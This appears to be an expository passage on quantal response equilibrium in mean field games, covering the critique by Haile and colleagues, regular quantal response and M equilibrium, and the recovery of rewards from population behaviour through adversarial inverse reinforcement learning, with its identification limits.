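The same construction works in a longer mean field game if the error distribution can differ by state and time. An analyst can take any observed policy that uses every action, compute the mean field and action values that the policy produces, and then choose error distributions that match the policy in each state.

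Haile and colleagues argued that any test of quantal response also tests an assumption about the errors. They did not conclude that quantal response is wrong. The usual assumption of independent Gumbel errors excludes some behaviour, but how much depends on the game. In the left-or-right game with $b = 0.5$, softmax with a freely chosen temperature can produce any share between 50% and 75% on the left, so a share of 90% would refute it. In the version where agents want company, softmax can produce every share strictly between 0 and 100%, so a single observation of that game cannot refute it.

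Comparing games gives a stronger test if the error distribution stays the same. Suppose 66% go left when the bonus is 0.5, and 65% when it is 0.6. Left's advantage has risen from 0.18 to 0.30, yet fewer agents choose it. No fixed distribution of errors can explain this. For games with more actions, Haile and colleagues rank the actions by how much their expected payoffs rose from one game to the other. For any k, the total probability of the top k actions must not fall. The test assumes that errors do not change with the payoffs, which the experiments with higher stakes call into question.

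### Regular quantal response

Goeree and colleagues replied by restricting the choice rule directly. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, every action has positive probability, and probabilities change continuously with expected payoffs. An action becomes more likely if its payoff rises while the others stay the same. The most important condition is monotonicity, which requires agents to choose better actions more often than worse ones and so rules out the skewed errors that sent 90% of agents to the worse side.

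Although these conditions need no particular formula, they exclude most outcomes in some games. In a version of matching pennies where a player receives 9 instead of 1 for one of the two ways of winning, the regular equilibria cover only a sixth of all possible outcomes. Goeree and colleagues also proved that the player must choose the action with the higher prize more often as that prize rises. Laboratory players do respond to their own prize, whereas the Nash equilibrium predicts no change because only the opponent has to adjust.

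Monotonicity can rule out sensible behaviour when a game contains duplicate actions. Suppose there is one door on the left and two on the right, and going right is slightly better. Sensible agents might go left 49% of the time and use each right-hand door about a quarter of the time. The left door is then the worst action but the most common one, which monotonicity excludes. The nested logit model, which corrects for duplicates, can violate monotonicity in the same way. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence of such violations, but a modeller still has to describe the actions sensibly before testing for monotonicity.

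### M equilibrium

The M equilibrium of Goeree and Louis keeps monotonicity but drops the assumption that agents forecast one another correctly. It consists of a set of choices and a set of beliefs, both as large as possible, that meet two conditions. An agent must be less likely to choose an action that looks worse given its beliefs. The agent's actions must also rank in the same order under those beliefs as under the other players' actual choices.

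In the left-or-right game with $b = 0.5$, this allows any share from 50% to 75% on the left, because left is the better side throughout that range. Agents may expect any share up to 75%. An agent who expects 10% is badly wrong, but learning the true share would not reverse its preference for left.

The set of choices contains every regular quantal response equilibrium, and in almost all games it contains nothing else. Finding it requires only comparing payoffs, not solving for a fixed point. The set is also small in games with many actions. In a game with three players and three actions each, one such set covers less than half a percent of all possible outcomes. Goeree and Louis argue that this answers the objection of Haile and colleagues, because a model that excludes so much can clearly be refuted. In their five matching games, average choices and beliefs all fell within the predicted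 sets.

The breadth of the prediction is also a weakness. If the bonus in the left-or-right game rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the range changes from 50–75% to 50–80%, so M equilibrium does not predict whether more agents will go left. In the game where agents want company, any majority makes its own side the better one, so every share is consistent with the model when all agents use the same policy. M equilibrium is also consistent with the differences in behaviour among the five matching games, but it does not explain them.

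### Recovering rewards from behaviour

Experimenters set the payoffs in a laboratory, but nobody knows exactly what the people in recorded traffic or epidemic data want. Inverse reinforcement learning infers their rewards from their behaviour. A Nash equilibrium is a poor basis for this inference because a single suboptimal action in the data would contradict it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, therefore assume that the data come from an entropy-regularised equilibrium. They start from a single-agent method in which a path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. If two paths are otherwise equally likely and one has a total reward 1 higher, that path occurs about 2.7 times as often at $\alpha = 1$. The method then searches for rewards that make the recorded paths as likely as possible.

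In a mean field game, every new guess about the rewards would normally require a new equilibrium and a new mean field. Chen and colleagues avoid this by taking the mean field from the data. Their algorithm first counts the share of recorded agents in each state at each time, then alternates between two steps:

1. Train a policy to maximise the estimated reward plus entropy against the recorded mean field.
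2. Train a classifier to distinguish recorded choices from the policy's choices.

The classifier gives the probability that a choice comes from the data as

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi_t(u \mid x)},$$

where $f$ contains the estimated reward. Training the classifier therefore also improves the reward estimate. When the policy imitates the data well, the classifier can no longer tell the two apart. As the number of recorded paths grows, the counted mean field approaches the true one. Chen and colleagues proved that replacing one with the other then does no harm in the limit, provided that the paths really come from a single entropy-regularised equilibrium.

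Tests of the method used five simulated games, including an epidemic, the spread of malware and a left-or-right game. Each game was solved with known rewards to generate paths of 50 steps. The method came closer to the original behaviour than two earlier methods, one based on a Nash equilibrium and the other on an equilibrium that is best for the whole population.

A harder test was to change the transition probabilities and see whether the learned rewards still predicted the right behaviour. The entropy-regularised method again did best, but it did not always do well. In the left-or-right game, the original agents received $-0.64$ on average, while a policy based on the learned rewards received $-1.70$. When the data came from an exact Nash equilibrium, the method that assumes such an equilibrium imitated the behaviour slightly better in all five games, but the entropy-regularised method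 was already ahead at $\alpha = 0.1$.

All the data in these tests came from computed equilibria, mostly of the kind the method assumes. The tests show that the method can recover useful rewards when its assumption holds, but they provide no evidence that real populations satisfy that assumption.

### Unusual preferences or errors

Even perfect data on behaviour do not determine the rewards. Suppose agents in the epidemic game lose an extra 1 when they catch the disease and get it back when they recover or the game ends. Their total reward on any path changes by an amount that depends only on their starting state, so they behave exactly as before. Chen and colleagues include a separate function in $f$ to absorb such changes, which reduces the ambiguity but does not remove all of it.

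The method also cannot separate the temperature $\alpha$ from the size of the rewards, because dividing all rewards and $\alpha$ by the same number leaves every softmax choice unchanged. Careful people with weak preferences can therefore produce the same data as careless people with strong ones. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and let the size of the rewards adjust.

Knowing some of the rewards helps, but one game may still not be enough to determine the others and $\alpha$. Suppose an analyst of the left-or-right game knows the loss from crowding and sees 66% of agents on the left. This share fits a bonus of 0.5 with $\alpha = 0.25$, and also a bonus of 1 with $\alpha = 1$. Wrong beliefs about the crowd could produce the same share, but the method assumes that agents' beliefs are correct.

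Haile and colleagues showed that unrestricted errors can turn any rewards into any behaviour. An analyst can therefore infer unknown rewards from behaviour in a single game only by making assumptions about the errors. Assumptions about preferences can also affect how well a model of errors fits the data. When independent errors failed to explain one set of matching pennies experiments, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey obtained a good fit by adding risk aversion.

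A second game can distinguish between some of these explanations. If the bonus in the example rises by 0.5, the share on the left becomes 81% under the first explanation and 74% under the second. This comparison assumes that the temperature stays the same when the rewards change, but in the experiments the temperature often changed too.
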